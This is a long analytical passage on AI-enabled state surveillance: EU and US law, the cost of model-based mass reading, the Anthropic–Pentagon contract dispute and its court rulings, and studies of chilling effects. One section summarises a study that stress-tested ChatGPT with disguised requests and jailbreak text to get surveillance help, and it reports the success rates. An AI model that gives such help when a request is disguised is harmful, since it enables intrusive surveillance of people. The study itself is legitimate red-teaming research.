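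The exemption doesn't cover police use of a security service's system to investigate ordinary crime. A company that sells one product for both purposes also has to meet the act's requirements for manufacturers. A security service that buys an ordinary commercial product may therefore get one that meets civilian standards, even though the service doesn't have to follow the act's rules for using it.

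The boundary is easy to blur, however. A planned bombing is both a serious crime and a threat to national security, so officials may be able to choose which label to use, and they have an obvious reason to prefer the one with fewer conditions.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU and larger than it, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. The convention excludes national defence. Countries also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national-security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, human rights and democratic institutions. This wording is somewhat stricter than the AI Act's, but it mostly restates duties that countries already had.

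Those older duties have some force. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had authorised it, but the court accepted that a country may run bulk interception with proper safeguards. The EU's highest court ruled in 2020, in a case that Privacy International brought, that a government that makes phone companies hand over data in bulk can't escape EU privacy law simply by citing national security. That ruling offers little protection when an agency gathers the data itself.

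### The case for separate rules

Supporters of the exemptions argue, with good reason, that if a security service had to publish what its face recognition can do and where it fails, a spy could learn how to avoid it. The EU's founding treaty also leaves national security solely to the member states, and governments might never have agreed to an AI Act that ignored this. Intelligence agencies exempt from one law are still subject to others, and parliaments, special courts and inspectors already oversee them.

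American experience gives this last argument some support. In February 2025 the surveillance court refused to approve a new category of Section 702 collection on drug trafficking, because the procedures did not explicitly set the higher standard that applies to information about Americans. It approved the category in April after the government changed the procedures. CyberScoop reported that in March 2026 the court renewed the programme but blocked certain tools for analysing communications, and that the Justice Department appealed. The ruling is secret, so it isn't known whether those tools use AI.

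But closed supervision can protect secrecy, so secrecy doesn't justify having no specific rules on AI. The AI Act already handles this problem for the police, who register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see. Security services could register theirs with a national inspector. The treaty argument applies only to rules made by the EU. National parliaments can still write their own, though the act doesn't require them to.

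Separate oversight works best when overseers have power and understand the technology. The FBI's violations continued for years under court supervision, and no court supervises surveillance under Executive Order 12333. In 2017 the EU's rights agency, FRA, recommended that countries give their oversight bodies technically qualified staff, which those bodies need even more now that they have to assess what a model can infer. Some exemption for security work is justified, but the European exemption is broader than the reasons for it require.

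### Rules written for human readers

Most of the data described here was in government hands, or on sale, before language models could do much with it. Now a machine can read all of it. Just Security describes how this could weaken several of the rules that protect Americans whose messages appear in foreign intelligence.

Agencies generally have to delete unreviewed information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official certifies that it has intelligence value. They could not review everything, so they presumably deleted much of it unread. An AI model could review the whole collection and draft a reason for keeping each item, and the official could then approve thousands at a time.

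Agencies also replace Americans' names in intelligence reports with labels such as "USP1". A reader who wants the name has to request it, which leaves a record. A model might identify the person from context, much as a model identified forum users in Lermen and colleagues' experiment, so a reader could learn the name without a recorded request.

The restrictions on searching apply when someone enters an American's name, phone number or other identifier. A model that searches by meaning can return information about an American whom nobody named. The FBI's official count of searches could therefore stay at a few thousand a year while its staff learned about many more people.

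These are predictions about what could happen. The government has not disclosed how it uses language models on this data, and an agency could instead use the models to strengthen the rules, for example by logging every question its staff ask.

A different problem arises if an agency trains a model on intercepted messages. Feldman (2026) argues in *The Collection Fallacy* that the people who wrote the rules under Executive Order 12333 were thinking of filing cabinets and databases, where a clerk can label, find and delete a record. Training turns records into statistical weights, so deleting a message from the database does not necessarily remove what the model learned from it. Feldman is right, but this problem probably affects less surveillance than the problems with searching do, because an agency can give messages to a finished model to read without training on them. The messages then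 remain separate records that the agency can still delete.

### The cost of reading a million people's messages

A simple calculation shows how much cheaper reading has become. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that an agency holds 20,000 tokens of messages, or about 15,000 words, for each of a million people:

1,000,000 people × 20,000 tokens = 20 billion tokens

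20 billion tokens × $1 per million tokens = $20,000

Analysts who spent half an hour on each person would need 500,000 hours, a year's work for about 250 people. At $50 an hour, that work would cost $25 million. Half an hour is optimistic, because most people would need about an hour to read 15,000 words.

The price of $1 is realistic. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 went on sale in October 2025 at $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. If it wrote a 500-token summary of each person, the total would be $22,500. With Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model released the following month at $5 and $25, the same job would cost $112,500, still less than half a percent of what the analysts would cost.

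An agency would also have to pay for the data, engineers and secure computers, which could easily cost more than reading the messages. Identifying pseudonymous people is more expensive, at $1 to $4 a profile in Lermen and colleagues' experiment, because the model has to search the web. Even with these costs, an agency no longer needs to save money by choosing whose messages to read.

### Errors and the cost of acting on them

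A model can read data on a million people more easily than it can pick out the few who are planning violence. Suppose there are 100 such people in the million, and the model flags 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. It would produce 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. The same arithmetic makes most alerts wrong when police use cameras to look for a few wanted people in a large crowd.

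If an investigator spent ten hours on each flag, checking them all would take about 101,000 hours and cost $5 million. That is more than 200 times the cost of using the cheaper model for the reading.

An agency can avoid most of this expense by not checking flags. It could refuse a visa, order extra questioning at the border or add a name to a watchlist based on the flag alone. The people wrongly flagged then suffer most of the harm, and the agency has little financial reason to reduce errors. Just Security points out that officials may also fear blame for ignoring a correct flag more than for acting on a wrong one.

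Language models can make intelligence analysis harder to check. US intelligence standards require analysts to cite sources for their claims and to separate what they know from what they infer. A model's answer may not come from any source a reader could check. Just Security notes that giving the model a fixed set of documents to cite may help, but the government hasn't revealed whether it does this.

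The sum is therefore a poor guide to how useful mass reading would be for stopping attacks, but a better guide to how easily a government could find a large group of people who share a characteristic, such as everyone who has criticised an immigration raid. Critics of a policy are much more common than bombers, so a larger share of the flags would be correct. A government that wanted to intimidate its opponents could also tolerate many mistakes.

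### What a public chatbot will help with

The examples so far concern governments with large budgets. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, October 2026) tested whether an ordinary chatbot would help somebody plan or build surveillance. The study used 110 requests in seven categories, such as designing camera networks, writing monitoring software, profiling individuals and spreading disinformation. Half were plain requests, and half used known tricks for getting around a model's refusals. Hussain ran them on the free public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026, without logging in, and reviewed every answer by hand.

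ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests (60%) and 40 of the 55 disguised ones (73%), or 73 of the 110 overall. When a standard text meant to overcome refusals was added, it helped with another eight of the plain requests. Among the single-topic categories, requests about physical infrastructure succeeded most often (80%) and those about disinformation and censorship least often (44%). In 35 of the 40 disguised requests that succeeded, the answer neither mentioned law or ethics nor suggested a less intrusive method.

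Hussain acknowledges that these percentages describe this set of requests, not how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. Some requests were for things a legitimate business might want, such as a facial-recognition camera system. Hussain ran each request only once in its basic form, and OpenAI does not disclose which version of the model answered. Hussain also did not build most of the systems to see whether they would work.

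The results matter more for small organisations than for the NSA, which has its own engineers and can order models that refuse less often. For an employer or a small-town police force that might previously have needed a consultant, a chatbot's refusals are one of the few obstacles that don't depend on a court.

### Reform proposals in the United States

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. In April the House had voted 235 to 191 to extend it for three years without a warrant requirement, according to Nextgov's *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension* (2026), but the two chambers did not agree on a long extension. But collection has continued. The surveillance court's yearly approvals remain valid until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The Brennan Center calculates that the latest one runs until 17 March 2027.

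If Congress does nothing, the law will expire and the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would be difficult with 350,000 targets. Two senior Republican senators have asked officials to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Privacy campaigners who hope the law will expire might therefore get surveillance with less court supervision than before.

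Some members of both parties want to renew Section 702 by adding it to the annual defence bill. As of 18 November they had not decided whether to do this, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the privacy site anoni.net. Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, were pushing for renewal before the new Congress takes office, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. That Congress will have a Democratic majority, which would probably reform the law, according to Baratta (2026) in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. More than 25 civil-liberties groups wrote to Congress on 12 November to oppose adding the renewal to the defence bill without a proper debate.

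Several bills go further than renewal. According to the Congressional Record on GovInfo, the SAFE Act would require a warrant to read Americans' messages, except in emergencies, and would stop agencies from buying personal data without a warrant. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have banned purchases of certain sensitive data, including by the Pentagon. It passed the House in 2024, but the Senate never took it up. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, a similar bipartisan bill, was still pending in July 2026.

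Banning agencies from buying data would probably do more to limit AI surveillance than any rule about AI, because agencies can't run models on records they don't have. The ban wouldn't cover data collected under Section 702 and Executive Order 12333. For that data, Just Security calls on Congress to require agencies to disclose how their models perform and to demonstrate that the rules on deletion, masking and searching still work.

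The White House has moved towards fewer written restrictions. On 5 June 2026 the Trump administration withdrew the Biden administration's 2024 rules on AI in national security. The replacement rules require respect for civil liberties and privacy law but leave the details to a framework that was due in September. Company contracts could also limit surveillance. OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon bar "deliberate" tracking of Americans, including with purchased data, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*.

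A Senate bill from Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require companies with military AI contracts of $100 million or more to tell the Pentagon about thefts, security weaknesses and models that behave in worrying ways, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The bill would help the Pentagon supervise its suppliers without limiting whom the Pentagon can watch.

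The defence bill was the most likely place for such a limit in 2026, because Congress passes one every year. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each approved a version, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged lawmakers to include strong safeguards in the final text. The two chambers were still negotiating that text in mid-November.

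## The dispute over "any lawful use" of commercial AI models

In early 2026, no statute clearly stopped the Pentagon from running AI on data it had bought about Americans. The most specific limits were in its contracts with AI companies. The Pentagon wanted to replace those limits with "any lawful use", a term that lets a government customer use a model for anything the law permits. Anthropic refused, and the lawsuits that followed revealed parts of the negotiations, including details of what the Pentagon had asked for.

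### From a contract term to a blacklist

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time, and it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting the company for 18 months.

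In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the military's general AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on Claude's use. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

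Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of government work. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs.

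Amodei (2026) refused two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the name the Defense Department now uses for itself). He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that Claude was essential. Hegseth's defenders could answer that both threats came from the same worry that the military depended on a supplier it couldn't command.

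On 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that day.

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the senior Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

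### The government's argument

The government's case can be broken into four steps:

1. Elected officials and the law decide what the military may do, and suppliers do not.
2. A supplier that forbids some lawful uses takes part of that decision for itself.
3. A supplier can build its own preferences into a model, and nobody can inspect a model well enough to rule this out.
4. A supplier that objects to lawful uses might therefore deliver a model that fails when troops need it, so the military should exclude that supplier.

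Amodei accepted the first step, writing that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

The second step is harder to assess. A company that declines to sell something usually isn't vetoing anything, because the customer can go elsewhere, but the complaint is stronger once the military has built its systems around one company's model. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that officials who wanted an exception to a limit would have to call the company in real time. If an army unit were using Claude to sort messages from a militia abroad and some of the senders turned out to be American, a ban on "mass" surveillance probably wouldn't apply. But somebody would have to decide, and a commander would reasonably want a military lawyer to do it.

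The evidence for the third step is mixed. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Researchers do struggle to explain why a model gives a particular answer. However, nothing in the record supports Michael's warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and cannot see what users type. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before using it.

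The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model before delivering it. This is possible, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other company's model. Accepting "any lawful use" wouldn't remove the danger, because a company that wanted to sabotage the military could sign the contract and do it anyway. The fourth step therefore depends mostly on whether officials trust the supplier.

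### Anthropic's argument

Amodei noted that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He argued that powerful AI can combine these scattered records into a full picture of anybody's life, "automatically and at massive scale". Lawmakers wrote the rules before this was possible, so a use may be legal without anyone having decided to allow it. Anthropic therefore did not want to supply Claude for mass domestic surveillance, even where the law permitted it.

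The premises about purchased data and what AI can do with it are well supported. Whether the law has fallen behind is a political judgement. Congress has known about these purchases for years without banning them, which could be seen as a failure to keep up or a choice to leave the practice alone. Voters also can't remove a company's chief executive, and a company can abandon its limits at any time, as Google did with its pledge on weapons.

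Even so, Anthropic was only refusing to sell its product for certain purposes, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Its position is also stronger than it looks because "lawful" often means whatever the government's lawyers consider lawful. Jake Laperruque, a privacy specialist writing for Tech Policy Press, notes that the executive branch has never published its reasons for thinking buying this data complies with the Fourth Amendment, and that no independent court has ruled on it.

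The argument about weapons, by contrast, concerned reliability. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but he thought current models made too many mistakes to choose and attack targets without a person. He said that Anthropic had offered to research the problem jointly with the Pentagon and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the military's version of Claude or block a forbidden use, so the two sides were fighting over limits that could only work as a promise. The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. A promise to observe the limits can still be useful, because it gives the supplier grounds to leave if it learns of a violation and gives an official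 who receives an improper order something to cite.

### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company filed two lawsuits on 9 March. The older law covers sensitive military systems and defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 refers instead to "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Companies have to challenge designations under the 2018 act in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

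Lin, who heard the case under the older law, blocked the government's measures in March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost all of its claims, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech. Some of her best evidence came from Michael's memo, in which he wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without causing alarm. The government also kept working with the company afterwards. In April the National Security Agency reportedly began using Anthropic's new model, Mythos, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

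The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a conflict, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

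In the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A recent dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

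Lin's account makes these incidents look less serious. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The overseas dispute began when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in the operation. The government did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop it, and before the designation Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

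The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million and acted against the company only after it refused the contract term.

Both courts relied on timing, but timing can't settle what motivated the punishment, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal of the contract and a public criticism of the government. The breadth of the punishment is better evidence, and it favours Lin's view of Hegseth's motives. He didn't need to forbid every contractor from doing unrelated business with Anthropic to keep Claude out of military systems. However, the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the formal exclusion under the 2018 act, a narrower measure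 that is easier to defend.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 act didn't cover Anthropic. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains the disagreement. The majority held that a company can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, just by controlling how it works. Henderson replied that Congress was worried about "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a supply chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

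The text of the act gives each side some support. "Manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, which suggests that it means hostile conduct, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. But Congress wrote "any person" in this act when it could have copied "adversary" from the older act.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably grant the request. In three major cases since 2018, the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that sided with the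 executive branch. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own supply chain. Lin blocked both the government-wide ban and the order against all business with contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", the phrase that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces the main clauses. The original agreement also barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information".

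That limit was weak because almost every surveillance programme has some constraint, such as a supervisor's approval or a deadline for deleting the data. The clause also ended with "as consistent with these authorities", which referred to a list of laws and orders that includes Executive Order 12333, under which agencies already collect data in bulk.

After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added stronger language to their contract on 2 March, stating that the model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The ban covers deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with personal data bought from companies. This was an improvement, since purchased data was central to Anthropic's argument. An officer who used the model to follow a particular American through purchased phone records would now appear to be breaking the contract.

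But the word "intentionally" leaves a large gap. When agencies collect foreign intelligence in bulk, they generally treat the inclusion of Americans as incidental. Laperruque calculates that if only 1% of the Muslim prayer app's 98 million users were American, the military's purchase of its data would have covered nearly a million Americans, without anyone setting out to track them. If an analyst then asks a model to find everyone in such a dataset whose movements look suspicious, the list may include Americans even though the analyst never asked about them.

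"Surveillance" is ambiguous too. The government has long maintained that the word covers collecting data but not searching data it already holds. The clause does mention the "use" of purchased data, which suggests it also covers analysis. But the published text doesn't define tracking or monitoring, so a government lawyer could argue that sorting a million people by risk is neither.

The new clause opens with the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", which can be read in two ways. The parties may be banning domestic surveillance and stating that this ban fits with existing law, or they may be banning only the domestic surveillance that the law already forbids. On the second reading, the clause adds almost nothing to "all lawful purposes". The specific mention of purchased data supports the first reading, because it would have little point if every purchase the government considers legal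 were still allowed.

OpenAI also says the contract refers to surveillance laws as they stand today, so a later change in the law couldn't loosen the limits. But the only document that the published clauses tie to a particular version is a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, dated January 2023. Holding the contract to today's surveillance laws would also do little to meet Anthropic's objection that those laws allow too much.

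According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. This exclusion covers the agencies with the most data, but Laperruque asks whether another military unit could run searches for them and whether the exclusion will last.

### Technical safeguards and the other companies

OpenAI responds to such doubts mainly by saying that it doesn't rely on the contract's wording alone. The models run only in the cloud, behind safety systems that OpenAI controls. These include classifiers, programs that check how people are using a model, and OpenAI can update them. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances stay involved, and OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it. The company says it is "confident" that mass surveillance of Americans cannot happen under these terms.

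These safeguards are stronger than a promise that nobody can check, but they have limits. A classifier can recognise a request to build a bomb from its content, but a request to find patterns in ten million location records looks much the same whether the phones belong to Iranians or Ohioans. OpenAI doesn't say how many staff are involved or how much of the classified work they can see. It would also find it hard to end the contract, having just watched how the government treated Anthropic. In an internal memo published by The Information, Amodei reportedly called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater".

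OpenAI's description also makes the government's technical case against Anthropic less convincing. OpenAI says it can monitor and block some uses of its models while the Pentagon is running them. Anthropic could do neither with the version of Claude it supplied. If the Pentagon's main fear was that a supplier might interfere during an operation, it chose the riskier arrangement. A more likely explanation is that it cared more about who makes the rules. OpenAI's limits largely restate the law, so a government can agree to them without conceding that a supplier may impose further restrictions.

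Less is known about the terms that other companies accepted. Anthropic was the only model-maker to refuse the Pentagon's standard, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The later agreements on classified networks allow "lawful operational use". OpenAI claims that some rivals reduced their technical safeguards for national-security customers and relied on usage policies instead. It doesn't name those rivals, and it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

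The companies didn't fully support the Pentagon. OpenAI told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and asked it to offer the same terms to every AI lab. Some OpenAI and Google employees also supported Anthropic in court, in a personal capacity.

### People who are not US persons

Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about how to protect Americans, but neither company's limits protected foreigners abroad. Amodei wrote that Anthropic supports AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions". OpenAI's clause covers "U.S. persons and nationals", so it seems to leave out many people living in the United States, such as foreign students and asylum seekers. The Fourth Amendment protects many of these people, but it may not cover data the government buys. This could matter along the Mexican border, parts of which the government has designated as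 "National Defense Areas". Laperruque mentions tracking people's movements there as one possible use of AI on purchased data.

There are good reasons to treat domestic surveillance differently from foreign surveillance. A government can arrest and prosecute the people it rules. They are also its voters, journalists and political opponents, so watching them can weaken the public's ability to stop the surveillance. Armed forces need to monitor foreign armies and can't realistically show individual suspicion of every soldier. American law makes much the same distinction, so it is easier for the Pentagon to accept in a contract.

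Irion (2026), in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, objects that protecting only Americans makes the rest of the world a legitimate target of mass surveillance by AI. The US Constitution doesn't limit the interception of foreigners' communications abroad, and the United States has accepted no enforceable treaty that would. If every country's companies protected only that country's citizens, everyone would be open to surveillance by every foreign government. Irion, who teaches information law in Amsterdam, wants binding international rules and thinks that in the meantime the EU should insist on the same safeguards for its citizens as Americans have.

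Foreigners are also not always beyond a government's reach. Israeli officers reportedly consulted recordings of Palestinians' phone calls when preparing air strikes, which is worse than most things that surveillance leads to at home. The need to watch foreign armies justifies a good deal of foreign intelligence, but it doesn't justify recording or profiling a whole civilian population. A company could allow the first and refuse the second. Microsoft applied a rule of this kind when it cut off some services to the Israeli defence ministry. (It hasn't had to show publicly that it would apply the rule to the Pentagon.)

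Irion doubts that contract terms will restrain the military and thinks only limits built into the model would be reliable. But the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation partly because of built-in limits. If its ruling stands, such limits could be the safeguard most likely to get a supplier excluded.

### What the Pentagon's pressure achieved

The dispute is strong evidence that a security agency tried to change the terms on which companies supply AI. The order of events is clear, the demand is in writing, and Hegseth backed it with a deadline and two threats. This is a form of procurement pull, though the Pentagon demanded a change to the contract more than a change to the model.

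The dispute also shows that the size of a contract can understate a government's influence. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $100 million a year. After the designation, more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the federal court for the Northern District of California that the measures together could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least twenty times the contract's annual value. Companies in a lawsuit have reason to overestimate their losses, but even a quarter of that sum would far exceed the contract's annual value.

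Anthropic kept both limits despite the pressure. That pressure may have worked better on the market as a whole, because the Pentagon could turn to companies that accepted its wording. It isn't clear how much those companies gave up. Some may have been willing to sign from the start, and OpenAI obtained its clause on purchased data after the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic.

None of this shows that the Pentagon used Claude, or any other commercial model, for mass surveillance of Americans. Neither court found that it had, and the one operation the two sides argued about was overseas. The Pentagon may have wanted "any lawful use" because it had such surveillance in mind, or because it objected to a supplier setting conditions. Hegseth's order of 9 January fits the second explanation somewhat better, because it applied to every AI contract, including those for software unrelated to surveillance.

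## How monitoring changes behaviour and what it achieves

A government that collects everyone's messages but never acts on them controls people only if being monitored changes how they behave. Supporters of surveillance also expect it to change behaviour, by deterring thieves and bombers. Researchers have tested for both effects, but mostly by studying technology older than today's AI.

### Punishment, uncertainty and denial

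Punishment is the simplest way for surveillance to change behaviour. The deterrent to breaking a rule is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. If police catch one litterer in a thousand, a $100 fine costs litterers ten cents each on average. If cameras and software caught half of them, the average would rise to $50 without any change in the law. The essay *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026) predicts systems that notice littering or jaywalking and fine people immediately. Speed cameras already work in a similar way.

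Surveillance can also discourage people from legal activities, which lawyers call a chilling effect. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer attributed it to fear of the courts, arguing that people avoid lawful acts near the legal limit because they don't know exactly where the limit is and don't trust judges to clear them. Another scholar, Daniel Solove, put more weight on vaguer worries, such as an official labelling someone a deviant or private information leaking.

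Denial works whether or not people are afraid. A turnstile in Hebron, for example, keeps a person out by staying shut. *An end to privacy* reports that Indian authorities used facial recognition to identify people at farmers' protests and threatened to cancel their passports. Police in Moscow reportedly use the technology pre-emptively to arrest people who might be on their way to a protest, according to Privacy International's *Facial recognition changes power balance of protests*.

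### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents about mass surveillance leaked by Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor. If surveillance deters lawful reading, people should have looked up fewer sensitive topics afterwards. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tested this by counting monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles matched terrorism-related keywords in a Homeland Security document. Their average monthly views fell 19%, from about 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million after them.

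A fall in the average could reflect a decline that was already under way, so Penney also fitted an equation of this kind:

views = baseline + a × months + b + c × months since June 2013

Here a is the monthly growth in views before the June 2013 disclosures, b is the sudden change in views that month, and c is the change in monthly growth from then on. Leaving out the article on Hamas, he estimated that views had been growing by 41,421 a month, dropped at once by 693,617 (about 24%), and then fell by 26,092 a month.

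Views of Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15% in the same month, so only roughly 10 percentage points of the sudden drop were specific to the terrorism articles. A comparison group of 25 articles on security agencies showed no similar fall, which makes a chilling effect more likely. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker had earlier found a 5% fall in Google searches for sensitive terms.

The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker because it depends on excluding the Hamas article, whose views rose sharply during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. With that article included, the long-term trend did not change significantly. Penney had a good reason to exclude it, but the spikes also show that people will read about a sensitive subject when they are interested enough.

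The study had no true control group either, since the news reached everyone. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 might have raised interest in terrorism for a few weeks, in which case some decline by June would have been normal. Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was watching. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), slightly below the midpoint.

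### Experiments on willingness to speak

In surveys, large shares of people tend to report censoring themselves. In one by the writers' group PEN America, 28% of writers said they had cut back on or avoided certain online activities for fear of surveillance. But people often say they care about privacy and then behave as if they don't, so experiments are more informative.

In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 news articles over six weeks. For each article, they randomly chose whether a participant got a version about data collection. For example, one version covered new abortion bans in American states, while the other covered women who were deleting period-tracking apps because of the bans. Participants then said how comfortable they would feel sharing an opinion on the subject online. They could also search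 for information about it and paste in a link, so the study measured behaviour as well as stated comfort.

After reading about data collection, the same people were less comfortable sharing opinions, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale, and their odds of searching fell by 13%. If half would otherwise have searched, about 47% would do so after the reading.

These effects are small but fairly convincing, because the study compares people with themselves. Their cause is less clear. The articles raised people's general sense of being watched by only 0.04 points, so readers may have been reacting to a specific danger in the story, such as a prosecutor obtaining data from an app. People who happened to receive more warnings were not consistently less comfortable overall, though most people received a similar number. The warnings also covered companies as well as governments.

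*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports an experiment in Kazakhstan, where the risks are greater. In November 2023, 5,025 people answered an online survey. Before some political questions, one group read a reminder that the government might be able to access information on their online activity. The reminder raised the share who chose "prefer not to answer" by about 3.3 percentage points. Most of the effect came from a question on whether protest is justified, which 28.6% of people who saw no reminder also declined to answer. The reminder had no effect on a harmless question about long working hours.

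A promise that encryption would protect the answers made no measurable difference. The reminder had much more effect on people who followed foreign media (6.1 points) than on those who didn't (0.9 points). Karpa suggests that better-informed people know which subjects are dangerous, but the others may also have already been as cautious as they would get.

Karpa's experiment measures the effect of being reminded of surveillance, not of living under it. The people who received no reminder lived in the same country, and fear may already explain many of their refusals. The total effect of surveillance could therefore be much larger than three points.

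Some studies find no effect. Festic and colleagues list an experiment in which teaching 500 Austrian students about data collection did not significantly change their behaviour. They also list a survey of 504 people in Hong Kong that found no direct chilling effect on expression after the national security law of 2020. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but responded by protecting their privacy and becoming more politically active.

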